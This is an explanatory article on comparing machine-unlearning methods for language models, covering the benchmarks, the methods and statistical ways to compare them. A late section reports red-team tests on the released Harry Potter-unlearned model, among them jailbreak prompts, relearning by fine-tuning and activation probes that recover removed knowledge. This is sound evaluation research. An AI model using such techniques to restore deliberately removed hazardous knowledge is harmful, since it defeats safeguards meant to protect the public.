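# How to compare machine unlearning methods that were tested on different tasks

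## Why do unlearning methods so often lack a common test?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Much of the demand for it comes from law. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the deletion of their personal data, and The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Neither group can just delete a file, because training spreads each document's contribution over billions of weights. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

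Early research on small classifiers aimed for exact unlearning, where the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the deleted data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe one such technique, SISA training. It splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only the sub-models trained on that record. Developers have to set this up before training starts, so it cannot be applied to a language model that already exists. Most work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, in which researchers fine-tune the finished model (train it a little further) with an objective meant to make it forget.

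The base model is the model an unlearning method is applied to. The forget set is the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. A retain-only model, trained without the forget set, shows what perfect unlearning would look like. Ren and colleagues use this model to define unlearning as finding a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to that of the retain-only model.

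Concept erasure is unlearning that targets a whole subject, such as a fictional world or (in image generators) an art style. No list of training examples defines such a target. A model learns about Harry Potter from the novels, but also from reviews, fan pages and jokes, and nobody can find every such passage in a web-scale corpus. The forget set is therefore only a sample of the subject, and nobody can train a true retain-only model.

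### The tasks

Five language-model tasks recur in this literature. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared codebase for unlearning experiments, sorts them by where the knowledge came from. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers add the knowledge by fine-tuning the model. In WMDP, RWKU and the Harry Potter task, an off-the-shelf model learned it in pre-training, its original training on web text.

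For *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a base model on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The unlearned model is compared with a retain-only model, which was fine-tuned on the remaining authors alone. The main score, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio computed for each question, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrased right answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the distributions of these ratios in the two models. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference, which may be because it had too few questions, since the smallest forget set has 40 and the largest 400. The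 second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a very low value for any one of them sharply lowers the score. TOFU is still in use, for example in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which also uses publicly released retain-only models.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on a set of BBC news articles and on the Harry Potter novels. For each, the researchers chose a base model that had not seen the text to be forgotten. They used Llama-2 7B for the articles, which were published after its release, and ICLM-7B for the novels, which were not in its pre-training data. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forget and retain sets together, and another, the retain-only model, on the retain set alone. They score six things: whether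 the unlearned model reproduces passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, whether an attacker can detect that they were in the training data, how well the model still does on the retain set, how well unlearning works with larger forget sets, and how well it works with repeated requests.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses it both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test its removal, though it attempts removal only for biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge comes from pre-training, and there is no retain-only model. The unlearning method uses a forget corpus of related research papers and GitHub documents, without access to the questions, and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Success means accuracy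 on the four-choice questions falls towards the 25% of random guessing, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stay up.

The unlearning targets in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) are 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. The benchmark supplies only the person's name and the original model, with no forget or retain corpus. Jin, Cao and colleagues suggest having the model write texts about the person and using those as the forget set. The knowledge again comes from pre-training, and no retain-only model exists. The benchmark scores methods on 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge, more than half of them adversarial (such as role play and reversed questions), on 11,379 probes of neighbouring facts, and on tests of general ability. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RWKU to unmodified off-the-shelf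 models, on the grounds that training them on the facts first would defeat the benchmark's purpose.

The Harry Potter task is the oldest of the five. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2 7B forget the novels, which it had learned in pre-training. They had no retain-only model to compare it with. Instead, they wrote 300 prompts to elicit knowledge of the novels, had GPT-4 help grade the completions, and combined the grades into a familiarity score. A second familiarity score uses 30 prompts and adds up the probability that the model gives to next words that reveal knowledge of the novels, such as "magic" after "Harry Potter studies". They used standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense to test whether the model kept its other abilities.

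More than one unlearning test therefore goes by the name "Harry Potter". The original task tests knowledge the model gained in pretraining and scores its familiarity with the novels. MUSE first fine-tunes the model on the novels, then measures word overlap and privacy leakage after unlearning. A third version uses multiple-choice questions about the novels. Because these scores measure different things, a table that lists them in one column gives little basis for comparing methods.

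### Which tasks test unlearning in the strict sense?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on terminology presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that most of this work should not be called unlearning. They reserve the term for a guarantee that the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, a precisely specified subset of the training data. Researchers can measure the distance between the two models in several ways, but the baseline is always the retrained model.

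TOFU meets this standard if people use it as designed. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers ran it without the retain-only model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE meets the standard in part, because its privacy score compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one, but its two memorisation scores treat lower as better. Yoon and colleagues interpret RWKU as measuring how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, and WMDP as measuring whether a capability has decreased. They do not classify the Harry Potter task, though they describe the method introduced with it as knowledge editing. That task also lacks a retrained reference, so the same reasoning would group it with RWKU and WMDP.

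MUSE's results support the complaint about "lower is better". On questions about the forgotten news articles, the retain-only model, which represents perfect unlearning, still scores 33.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. Plain gradient ascent, the crudest method (explained below), breaks the model, scoring 0.0 on both these questions and the retain set. Yet it would rank above the retain-only model if only the forgetting scores were compared.

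Yoon and colleagues also worry about what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces taken without permission and must later unlearn them. A model that refuses every question from that dataset can pass an output test, yet it may keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the traces. A model retrained without them would lack that skill, so a strictly unlearned model should lack it too.

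One objection is that retraining a frontier model is infeasible. They reply that a researcher can state a proxy or describe the aim as suppression. Another objection is that, for many deployments, it is enough that the model does not answer. They agree, but want that aim to have its own name and baseline. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualifier came with a matching standard of evidence.

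Researchers disagree about which methods remove knowledge and which only suppress it. Ren and colleagues also separate removal from suppression, but they sort methods by intention, so they count gradient ascent and its descendant NPO as removal. Yoon and colleagues sort by guarantee and classify the same two methods as suppression of output likelihood. Both place RMU outside true removal. Whichever terms one prefers, the dispute matters for comparisons because a method that drives accuracy down to chance has a different goal from one that imitates a retain-only model. A good score on one task may not even be desirable on the other.

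### How the methods work

The simplest idea is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the correct next word. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Gradient difference adds a second term to protect the retain set:

L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

Here L(forget) and L(retain) are the average next-word losses on the two sets. In the version that Maini and colleagues ran on TOFU, each step pairs every forget example with a random retain example, then raises the loss on the forget examples and lowers it on the retain examples. They credit the method to work by Liu and colleagues from 2022, so it is older than any of the five tasks. Its weakness is that L(forget) has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep improving the total by making the model worse on the forget set long after the information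 is gone. Maini and colleagues saw models start to produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the data, even with methods that had access to the retain set.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a brake on this. It treats each forget-set answer y to a question x as a response to avoid, and compares the current model's probability π with the probability π₀ that the original model gave:

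L = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating the formula shows that each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the ratio π/π₀. At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight shrinks towards zero and the updates stop. With β at 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the weight falls to roughly 0.013 when every piece of a fifty-word-piece answer has become about 2.7 times less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, tests it on TOFU and counts a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

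NPO's brake does not replace a retain term. When Lee and colleagues ran NPO without one on MUSE, utility fell to zero on both the news and books datasets, as it did with gradient ascent. They therefore also tested NPO with each of two retain terms, so "NPO" in a results table can refer to any of three versions.

SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues proposed later in 2024, drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length |y|:

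L = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π(y|x) − γ )

The constant γ sets a margin. The probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so without the division by length, a long answer would look forgotten just because it is long. Fan and colleagues tested SimNPO on TOFU and MUSE, among other settings.

RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves output probabilities alone and works on activations, the internal numbers that a layer of the network passes on to the next. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out the recipe. Before training, draw a random direction u of length one and choose a size c. Then fine-tune so that, on forget text, the activations h(x) at one chosen layer move to the point c·u, while on retain text they stay where the frozen original model had them, h₀(x):

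L = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The activations for every hazardous passage end up at the same meaningless point, and the later layers can do little with them. The weight α sets how strongly the second term protects other text. Training updates only a selected group of layers, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the updated layers and c as separate settings to tune. The right c is hard to carry over from one model to another because, as *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out, the natural size of the activations varies with the layer and the input. One later variant adapts c to the size of the original activations. Another, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), limits the change to minor directions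 of the activations, which makes it harder to reverse by relearning.

RMU was built for WMDP, but one version of the WMDP paper reports scores for a different method, CUT, and these can't be quoted as RMU scores. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* in the ICML 2024 proceedings has 3,668 questions and a method named RMU. Another version has 4,157 questions and a method named CUT, as does the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page. On hazardous text, CUT starts with the original activations, adds those for "You are a novice at" a topic, and subtracts those for "You are an expert at" it, whereas RMU discards the original activations and uses a random direction.

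The method from the Harry Potter task, usually called WHP after its paper, tries to approximate the next-word predictions of a model never trained on the books. Eldan and Russinovich do this in four steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model leans towards Harry Potter even without a cue, so any word whose score rises in it is suspect.
2. Have GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland substitutes: "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". Run the original model on the text with the substitutes in place and record its next-word scores, v(base).
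3. Lower the scores of the suspect words: v(generic) = v(base) − α · ReLU( v(reinforced) − v(base) ). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only words that the reinforced model favours lose ground. The top-scoring word becomes the new label.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the real text of the books with these generic labels as the correct answers, for about 150 steps.

After unlearning, the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". By step 120, the familiarity score from completions had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge, one of the general benchmarks, had fallen from 0.440 to 0.414. The reinforced model alone had little effect, and the substitutes alone reduced general ability more for the same amount of forgetting. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that the novels' many peculiar names helped, and they doubt that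 the technique would work unchanged on non-fiction, where the target is a set of ideas with few such names.

RepNoise, or representation noising, was designed for a different kind of task. Rosati and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to protect published models against people who would fine-tune them into harmful behaviour. It combines gradient ascent on harmful text with a term that makes the activations on that text resemble Gaussian noise and a term that preserves behaviour on harmless text. It resembles RMU, except that it scatters the activations on the text to be forgotten, whereas RMU sends them all to one point. RepNoise appears in unlearning tables because other researchers used it as a baseline.

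Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduce Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM, which uses the model's own sense of who would write a given text. They run the original model on a forget passage three times: as it stands, after a prefix that attributes it to an expert on the topic, and after a prefix that attributes it to a novice. The target for the erased model is

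P(erased) ∝ P(word) · [ P(word | novice) / P(word | expert) ]^η

where η sets the strength. Take a word that the original model gives a probability of 0.2, and suppose that it gets 0.4 after the expert prefix and 0.1 after the novice prefix. With η at 1 its weight falls to 0.05, before rescaling makes all the probabilities add up to one. Fine-tuning then pulls the model towards this distribution on forget text and towards its original distribution on retain text. For small models a third term trains on passages generated from the target distribution itself, to keep the prose fluent. All changes go into low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices, in the early layers. Gandikota and colleagues built ELM for the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and also tried it on Harry Potter, with the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier in place of familiarity scores.

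Nearly all of these methods have a setting that controls the strength of unlearning, such as c in RMU or η in ELM. Raising it usually makes the model forget more but also does more damage to its other abilities. Each method therefore has a trade-off curve between forgetting and utility, and the result in a published table is one point on that curve. That point depends partly on the tuning budget, which is the number of settings researchers tried before reporting the best run.

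### The empty cells

A method's original tasks are the ones its developers tested it on, and all other tasks are new. The table marks the original tasks. SimNPO has no row because it is a refinement of NPO.

| Method | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP | RWKU | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | | | | | |
| NPO | ● | | | | |
| RMU | | | ● | | |
| WHP | | | | | ● |
| RepNoise | | | | | |
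| ELM | | | ● | | ● |

Five of the table's thirty cells are filled. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six methods, only two share an original task. ELM and RMU were both tested on WMDP, and ELM and WHP were both tested on Harry Potter. ELM and WHP were scored differently, though, so they share a subject more than a test.

Fifteen of the twenty-five empty cells are empty because the task did not yet exist when the method appeared. WHP dates from October 2023 and TOFU from January 2024. RWKU and MUSE followed in June and July 2024, after NPO, RMU and RepNoise had come out.

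The other ten are harder to explain, but differences in purpose are part of the reason. Gandikota and colleagues contrast their interest in broad, real-world concepts with benchmarks that delete artificial sets, so TOFU was not an obvious choice for them. Li and colleagues developed their method together with WMDP, to show that progress on the benchmark was possible. The methods also need different inputs, which not every task supplies. ELM needs a topic on which one can be an expert or a novice, and it is not clear what that would be for ten invented novelists. WHP needs distinctive names to replace. Gradient difference needs a retain set, which RWKU does not provide.

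Dorna and colleagues give another reason, which is that implementations are often tied to one set-up, so moving a method to a new task means rewriting the data handling, the training loop or the scoring. Their framework makes this easier for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and its nine methods include gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. It does not include the methods WHP, RepNoise and ELM, or the RWKU and Harry Potter tasks.

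There are four ways to fill a missing cell in a comparison of two methods tested on different tasks. The easiest is to quote a result from the method's own paper or from a third party that has already run it on the task. Another is to take a published unlearned model and test it on the new task's questions. Eldan and Russinovich released their WHP model so that others could test it. This only works if the model has unlearned the material that the new task covers. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter offers no evidence of how well WHP would work on virology.

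The remaining two ways produce a new unlearned model. A rerun applies the method's original code to the new base model or the new task. A reimplementation rewrites the method from its description, usually inside another codebase, and can differ from the original. The WHP baseline in MUSE, for example, subtracts the reinforced model's predictions during text generation and omits the original's dictionary of substitutes and final fine-tuning. Both ways allow a positive control, which is to check that the code reproduces the published result on the original task before judging the method on the new one.

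## Can published results on different tasks be compared without new experiments?

Medical researchers often face the same gap. Two drugs may each have beaten a placebo in separate trials, while nobody has tried one against the other. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*, a review of ways to estimate the missing result, traces the earliest and simplest to Bucher and colleagues in 1997. Call the drugs A and B and the placebo C. Then

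d(AB) = d(AC) − d(BC)

where d(AC) is the measured effect of A against C, and so on. If A lowers blood pressure by 12 points more than the placebo does and B by 8 points more, the estimated lead of A over B is 4 points.

The indirect estimate is less precise than either of the results it combines, because their variances add. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* gives the rule as V(AB) = V(AC) + V(BC), where V is the square of the standard error. Standard errors of 3 and 4 points in the two trials produce one of 5 points in the indirect estimate. If researchers split a fixed number of equally informative trials evenly between A against C and B against C, the variance of the result is four times what it would be if every trial compared A with B directly.

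The method also assumes that each treatment's effect relative to the reference is constant across the study populations, as *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* states formally. Under this assumption, drug A would have had the same advantage over the placebo among the patients in B's trial. Comparisons without a common reference need much stronger assumptions. *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* lists several things that can distort the estimate, including differences in study design, in how researchers measured the outcome, and in patient characteristics that change how well a treatment works. In unlearning, these correspond respectively to differences in the training set-up, the choice of score, and the base model and subject.

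When no direct trial exists, researchers can't check an indirect estimate against one, so they have to argue that the studies are similar enough. Many don't. *Indirect Comparisons* assessed 43 published reviews and found that only 11 stated the similarity assumption.

### A worked example with RMU and WHP

In unlearning, the base model before any unlearning can stand in for the placebo. The two tasks also need a common scale. If both use four-choice questions, random guessing earns 25%, and a natural score is the share of above-chance accuracy that a method removes:

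share removed = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 25)

The accuracies come from Gandikota and colleagues, who compared ELM with older methods on both WMDP and Harry Potter questions. The shares in brackets are calculated with the formula.

| Method | WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| RMU | 30.5 (86%) | 51.0 (37%) |
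| WHP | not run | 58.6 (19%) |
| ELM | 29.7 (88%) | 38.3 (68%) |

Suppose the only known results were RMU's on biology and WHP's on Harry Potter. RMU removed 33.9 of 39.4 points above chance (86%), and WHP removed 7.8 of 41.4 (19%). The indirect estimate puts RMU ahead by 67 percentage points.

On the same Harry Potter test, RMU removed 37%, which put RMU ahead by 18 points. The indirect estimate of 67 points had the order right but was more than three times the measured lead. The measured lead also depends on how well Gandikota and colleagues ported RMU to the new task. They trained it through low-rank adapters, and they write that a more thorough search of settings may be needed to establish its limits there. A better port would raise the 37% and bring the direct result closer to the indirect one. The gap between 67 and 18 therefore reflects both a real difference between the tasks and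 any performance lost in the port.

A weakness of this calculation is that its "placebo" is two different models, Zephyr on one side and Llama-2 on the other. ELM is a better reference because the same team ran it on both tasks. RMU trails ELM by 2 points on biology and WHP trails ELM by 49 on Harry Potter, which implies that RMU leads WHP by 47 points. This estimate is closer to RMU's actual lead on Harry Potter, 18 points, because comparing with ELM allows for some of the difference in difficulty between the tasks. The rest of the error arises because the constancy assumption fails, as RMU trails ELM by 2 points on biology but by 31 on Harry Potter.

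The comparison also depends on the base model. Gandikota and colleagues also ran RMU on Llama-3-8B, where biology accuracy fell from 71.2 to 49.4, a share of 47%. With that result, the first calculation would have given RMU a lead of 28 points instead of 67. The score also doesn't account for damage, so a method that reduced the model to random guessing on everything would score 100%. The published table gives single accuracies without standard errors, so readers can't use the variance formula to calculate the uncertainty in any of these leads.

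When both direct and indirect results exist, medical researchers sometimes pool them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. *Simulation evaluation of statistical properties of methods* notes that pooling assumes the two agree. Here they differ by 49 points, so averaging them would make little sense.

### One method, one task, two verdicts

An indirect comparison also needs a dependable result for each method on its own task, which can be hard to find. For example, two teams report scores for RMU on the version of TOFU that removes 10% of the authors, both using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters.

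Dorna and colleagues report a utility of 0.61 for RMU, compared with 1.00 for the model before unlearning. Their forgetting score (higher means more forgotten) is 0.47 for RMU and 0.31 for the retain-only model. By these numbers, RMU forgets more than it needs to and loses much of its utility. Batorski and Swoboda (2026) report nearly the opposite in *EvoMU*, which presents a system that uses a language model to invent new unlearning losses. RMU's utility is 0.57, compared with 0.60 before unlearning, and it falls short of the retain-only model on all three measures of forgetting. They describe it as preserving utility but forgetting too little.

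The two utility figures, 0.57 and 0.61, measure different things. Batorski and Swoboda's 0.57 is TOFU's own model utility, unscaled, and it means RMU kept 95% of the starting value. Dorna and colleagues divide model utility by its starting value, then take the harmonic mean of that ratio and a fluency score, which uses a classifier to detect gibberish in answers to questions about the forgotten authors. If model utility was at 95% of its starting value in their test too, their combined score of 0.61 requires fluency of about 0.45. That is plausible because RMU's answers on forgotten subjects are often incoherent, so the two results may agree about general utility.

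The forgetting scores differ in a similar way. Dorna and colleagues take the harmonic mean of four measures: extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest), exact memorisation, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and the truth ratio. They invert each one so that a higher score means more forgetting. A harmonic mean is never lower than its smallest component, so the retain-only model, which scored 0.31 overall, must have scored 0.31 or less on at least one of the four. In Batorski and Swoboda's table, the retain-only model scores 0.94 on extraction strength and 0.88 on answer probability. The low component is therefore probably exact memorisation or the truth ratio, and Batorski and Swoboda's forgetting measures include neither. RMU could beat the retain-only model on one of those two and still leave the right answers too probable.

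The training differed too. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for RMU, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, and chose the run with the best balance of forgetting and utility. Batorski and Swoboda describe training low-rank adapters on TOFU at a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times Dorna and colleagues' highest. Adapters usually need higher rates, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But if they trained RMU this way, the two teams probably measured different points on its trade-off between forgetting and utility, using different metrics. How well RMU appears to do on TOFU depends on which result is quoted.

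### What happened in network pruning

Researchers on network pruning faced this problem earlier. Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller, so each method trades size against accuracy, much as unlearning trades forgetting against utility. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered the results of 81 papers but could not work out which methods were best, because the papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, and the most common combination of dataset and architecture appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one.

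To correct for different starting models, most papers reported the change in accuracy, which is the same idea as the share removed above. Blalock and colleagues tested this correction. They trained two copies of one architecture at different learning rates and pruned each with two methods. Global pruning removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, while layerwise pruning removes the smallest in each layer. When both methods started from the same copy, layerwise pruning never did better. Yet layerwise pruning on the second copy seemed to beat global pruning on the first, even when they compared changes in accuracy. Some starting models are easier to prune, and if the same holds for unlearning, subtracting or dividing by the base model's score cannot make results from two base models comparable.

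The choice of dataset, metric and settings also mattered. Global pruning gave higher accuracy than layerwise pruning at a fixed model size, but lower accuracy at a fixed theoretical speed-up. In the published results for one popular network, different ways of fine-tuning after the same basic kind of pruning produced nearly as much variation as different pruning methods.

The pooled pruning literature still supported broad claims that many papers had tested in their own way, such as that pruning can shrink networks considerably with little loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat removing weights at random when the amount removed is large. Scattered results on unlearning can likewise show that a family of methods tends to work, or tends to damage the model, but ranking two particular methods requires a much finer comparison.

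Blalock and colleagues released a shared codebase, ShrinkBench, to make future comparisons fair, but shared code helps only if researchers adopt it and agree on how to use it. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) later found that several papers had used severely sub-optimal settings, and *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) still found inconsistent settings that biased comparisons.

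Pooling works better when many papers share a dataset. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) proposed adapting clinical meta-analysis to computational methods. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) does something similar for graph learning, where the data are networks of linked items. It collects 27,723 published results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. On some older, text-heavy datasets, many papers contain no result better than the best published one for a multilayer perceptron, a basic network that ignores the links. Comparing published results can therefore reveal a weak baseline without new experiments. But the leaderboard only compares results within each dataset, and it has to work around details the papers leave out. For example, when a paper gives a standard deviation but not the number of runs, the analysis assumes four.

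### Ranking methods with missing scores

Some statistical methods are designed for tables with missing scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scores on each task with a ranking, which removes the problem of different scales. If a system has no score on a task, the method averages over every position it could have taken. For example, if X beat Y on a task and Z wasn't tested, there are three possible orders: ZXY, XZY and XYZ. Z beats X in one of them and Y in two, so Z gets ⅓ of a win over X and ⅔ of a win over Y. Two systems that both lack a score get half a win each. The final ranking comes from adding up the wins over all tasks, which is called the Borda count.

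We can apply the method to RMU, WHP and ELM without using the ported RMU result. On biology, ELM beat RMU, so the untested WHP gets ⅔ of a win over RMU. On Harry Potter, ELM beat WHP, so the untested RMU gets ⅔ of a win over WHP. ELM comes first with 3⅓ wins, and RMU and WHP tie at 1⅓ each. This result is more cautious than the 67-point lead, but it ignores that RMU nearly matched ELM while WHP was far behind.

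Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from complete benchmarks and checking how well it recovered the full ranking. With between 5% and 40% of scores missing, it did clearly better than averaging the remaining scores. The unlearning literature is a harder case because 83% of the cells in the table of original tasks above are empty, and not at random. At 90% confidence, the method's uncertainty formula can separate two systems only if one wins at least five direct comparisons against the other, with no losses. RMU and WHP have no direct comparisons on their original tasks.

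Other methods keep the size of the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits an S-shaped curve through the known scores:

expected score = σ( α · (C − D) )

where σ is the same function as in the NPO formula and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. For unlearning, C would be the strength of a method and D the resistance of a task. If the only results are RMU on biology and WHP on Harry Potter, this model has no unique answer. Adding 10 to both WHP's strength and the resistance of the Harry Potter task leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether WHP is weaker or stronger than RMU. Results for ELM on both tasks would link the two scales. Even for ordinary benchmarks, though, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this kind of stitching as largely untested.

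The link also depends on the same assumption as the medical method, that one number describes a method's strength on every task. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) similarly fits curves that share a single ordering of models across all benchmarks. It accepts only scores with documented settings and enough other results for the same model and the same benchmark, and it offers an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. RMU's gap to ELM would need such a correction, because it is 2 points on one task and 31 on the other. With only one or two scores per method, the only reliable way to estimate how WHP would depart from the common ordering on biology is to run it there.

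## When should a comparison reuse the weights that the authors released?

When published scores aren't enough to compare methods, the easiest new experiment is to download a method's released weights and score them on the new test. Gandikota and colleagues did this with WHP, and with RMU on Zephyr-7B.

The main reason to reuse released weights is that the method's own developers chose to publish them, so nobody can blame a poor result on a bug in someone else's port or a careless choice of learning rate. This matters most for a complicated method such as WHP. Eldan and Russinovich leave some details to their code repository, such as how to line up an expression with a substitute that splits into a different number of word pieces. The simplified WHP baseline in MUSE shows how much a reimplementation can differ from the original. Reuse also saves work, but little computing in this case, because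 making the WHP model took only about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, compared with more than 184,000 for pre-training Llama-2 7B.

The main argument against reusing released weights is that they are a single result, with one base model, one target and one strength. Strength depends on how long training runs. In the WHP training log, the familiarity score from completions fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 steps, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge dropped by less than one point. By step 80 familiarity had reached 0.007, and it stayed there until step 120 while all seven general benchmarks slipped a little further. Someone who wants a gentler or a stronger version can't get it from the published model. It also isn't obvious which step the published scores describe, because the benchmark scores in the paper's main comparison match step 80, the log runs to step 120, and the recipe suggests about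 150 steps.

The developers also selected the checkpoint with their own test in mind. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4's grades of Harry Potter completions to guide their search for settings. They found GPT-4 inaccurate at grading, so they inspected the final model's completions by hand. WHP's settings were therefore chosen because they looked good on completions, which puts the model at a disadvantage on any other test against a model tuned for that test.

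Reusing the released weights is the right choice when the question is whether a particular published model retains the information that unlearning was meant to remove. Results from those weights are much weaker evidence about what the method could do with other settings.

### The released WHP model

Eldan and Russinovich had good results on their own tests. Their second familiarity score, based on next-word probabilities, fell from 0.244 to 0.006, in line with the first, and no general benchmark fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. They found a few leaks, such as the model still mentioning Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools and still being able to supply the wizarding insult "Mudblood". They judged that these leaks revealed no more than an encyclopedia article would. They published the weights because, they wrote, checking for unlearning is adversarial, much like jailbreaking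 (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first measured the familiarity score and found that WHP scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model. Eldan and Russinovich's figures show a fall of 98%, to 0.007. Both teams gave a completion five times as much credit for revealing a detail unique to the books as for just sounding like fantasy. But Lynch and colleagues graded with a newer version of GPT-4, and the two teams may also have measured different checkpoints. Neither paper separates these possible causes. The two scores for nominally the same model differ by a factor of about thirteen, so a researcher who compares the published 0.007 with a new measurement of another method could be badly misled.

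Lynch and colleagues then tried to recover the missing knowledge, and some of their results favour WHP. It stayed less familiar with Harry Potter than Llama-2 when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, although Llama-2 itself did poorly in those languages. Two jailbreak prompts, one of them about a grandmother who used to read the books aloud, raised WHP's familiarity score only modestly. Telling Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter reduced its familiarity less than WHP's unlearning did.

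WHP did worse on other tests. Its familiarity with the novels rose when the prompt included a summary of the series or the first few lines of the first book. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the novels, brought familiarity close to the level of the original Llama-2. WHP had also lost familiarity with four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, a loss that the general benchmarks had not detected.

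The largest change came from switching to trivia. Lynch and colleagues produced 1,239 questions with GPT-4's help and asked them in two forms. WHP did almost as well as Llama-2 when choosing between two answers and slightly better when writing a short answer. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes worked as well on WHP as on Llama-2 for the easier questions and slightly less well for the harder ones. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another response to the WHP paper, also concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported.

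### Is trivia a fair test of WHP?

One defence of WHP is that its developers trained it to stop producing Harry Potter text, so it shouldn't have to fail multiple-choice questions. Lynch and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. To get a high familiarity score, a model must write words specific to the books, which WHP was trained to avoid, but it can choose between A and B without writing them. If a company only wants its chatbot to stop continuing the novels, the completion test is the relevant one, and WHP does reasonably well on it.

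But Eldan and Russinovich had a larger aim. They wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to "generate or recall" Harry Potter content, and described the goal as forgetting the link between Harry Potter and magic. A model without that link should do poorly on Harry Potter trivia in any format.

The short-answer results are also hard to reconcile with the defence. Many of those answers require the model to write names from the books, and WHP still did at least as well as the original, so avoiding certain words can't be the whole explanation. More likely, fine-tuning mostly on passages from the novels changed how the model continues a story but had little effect on how it answers questions.

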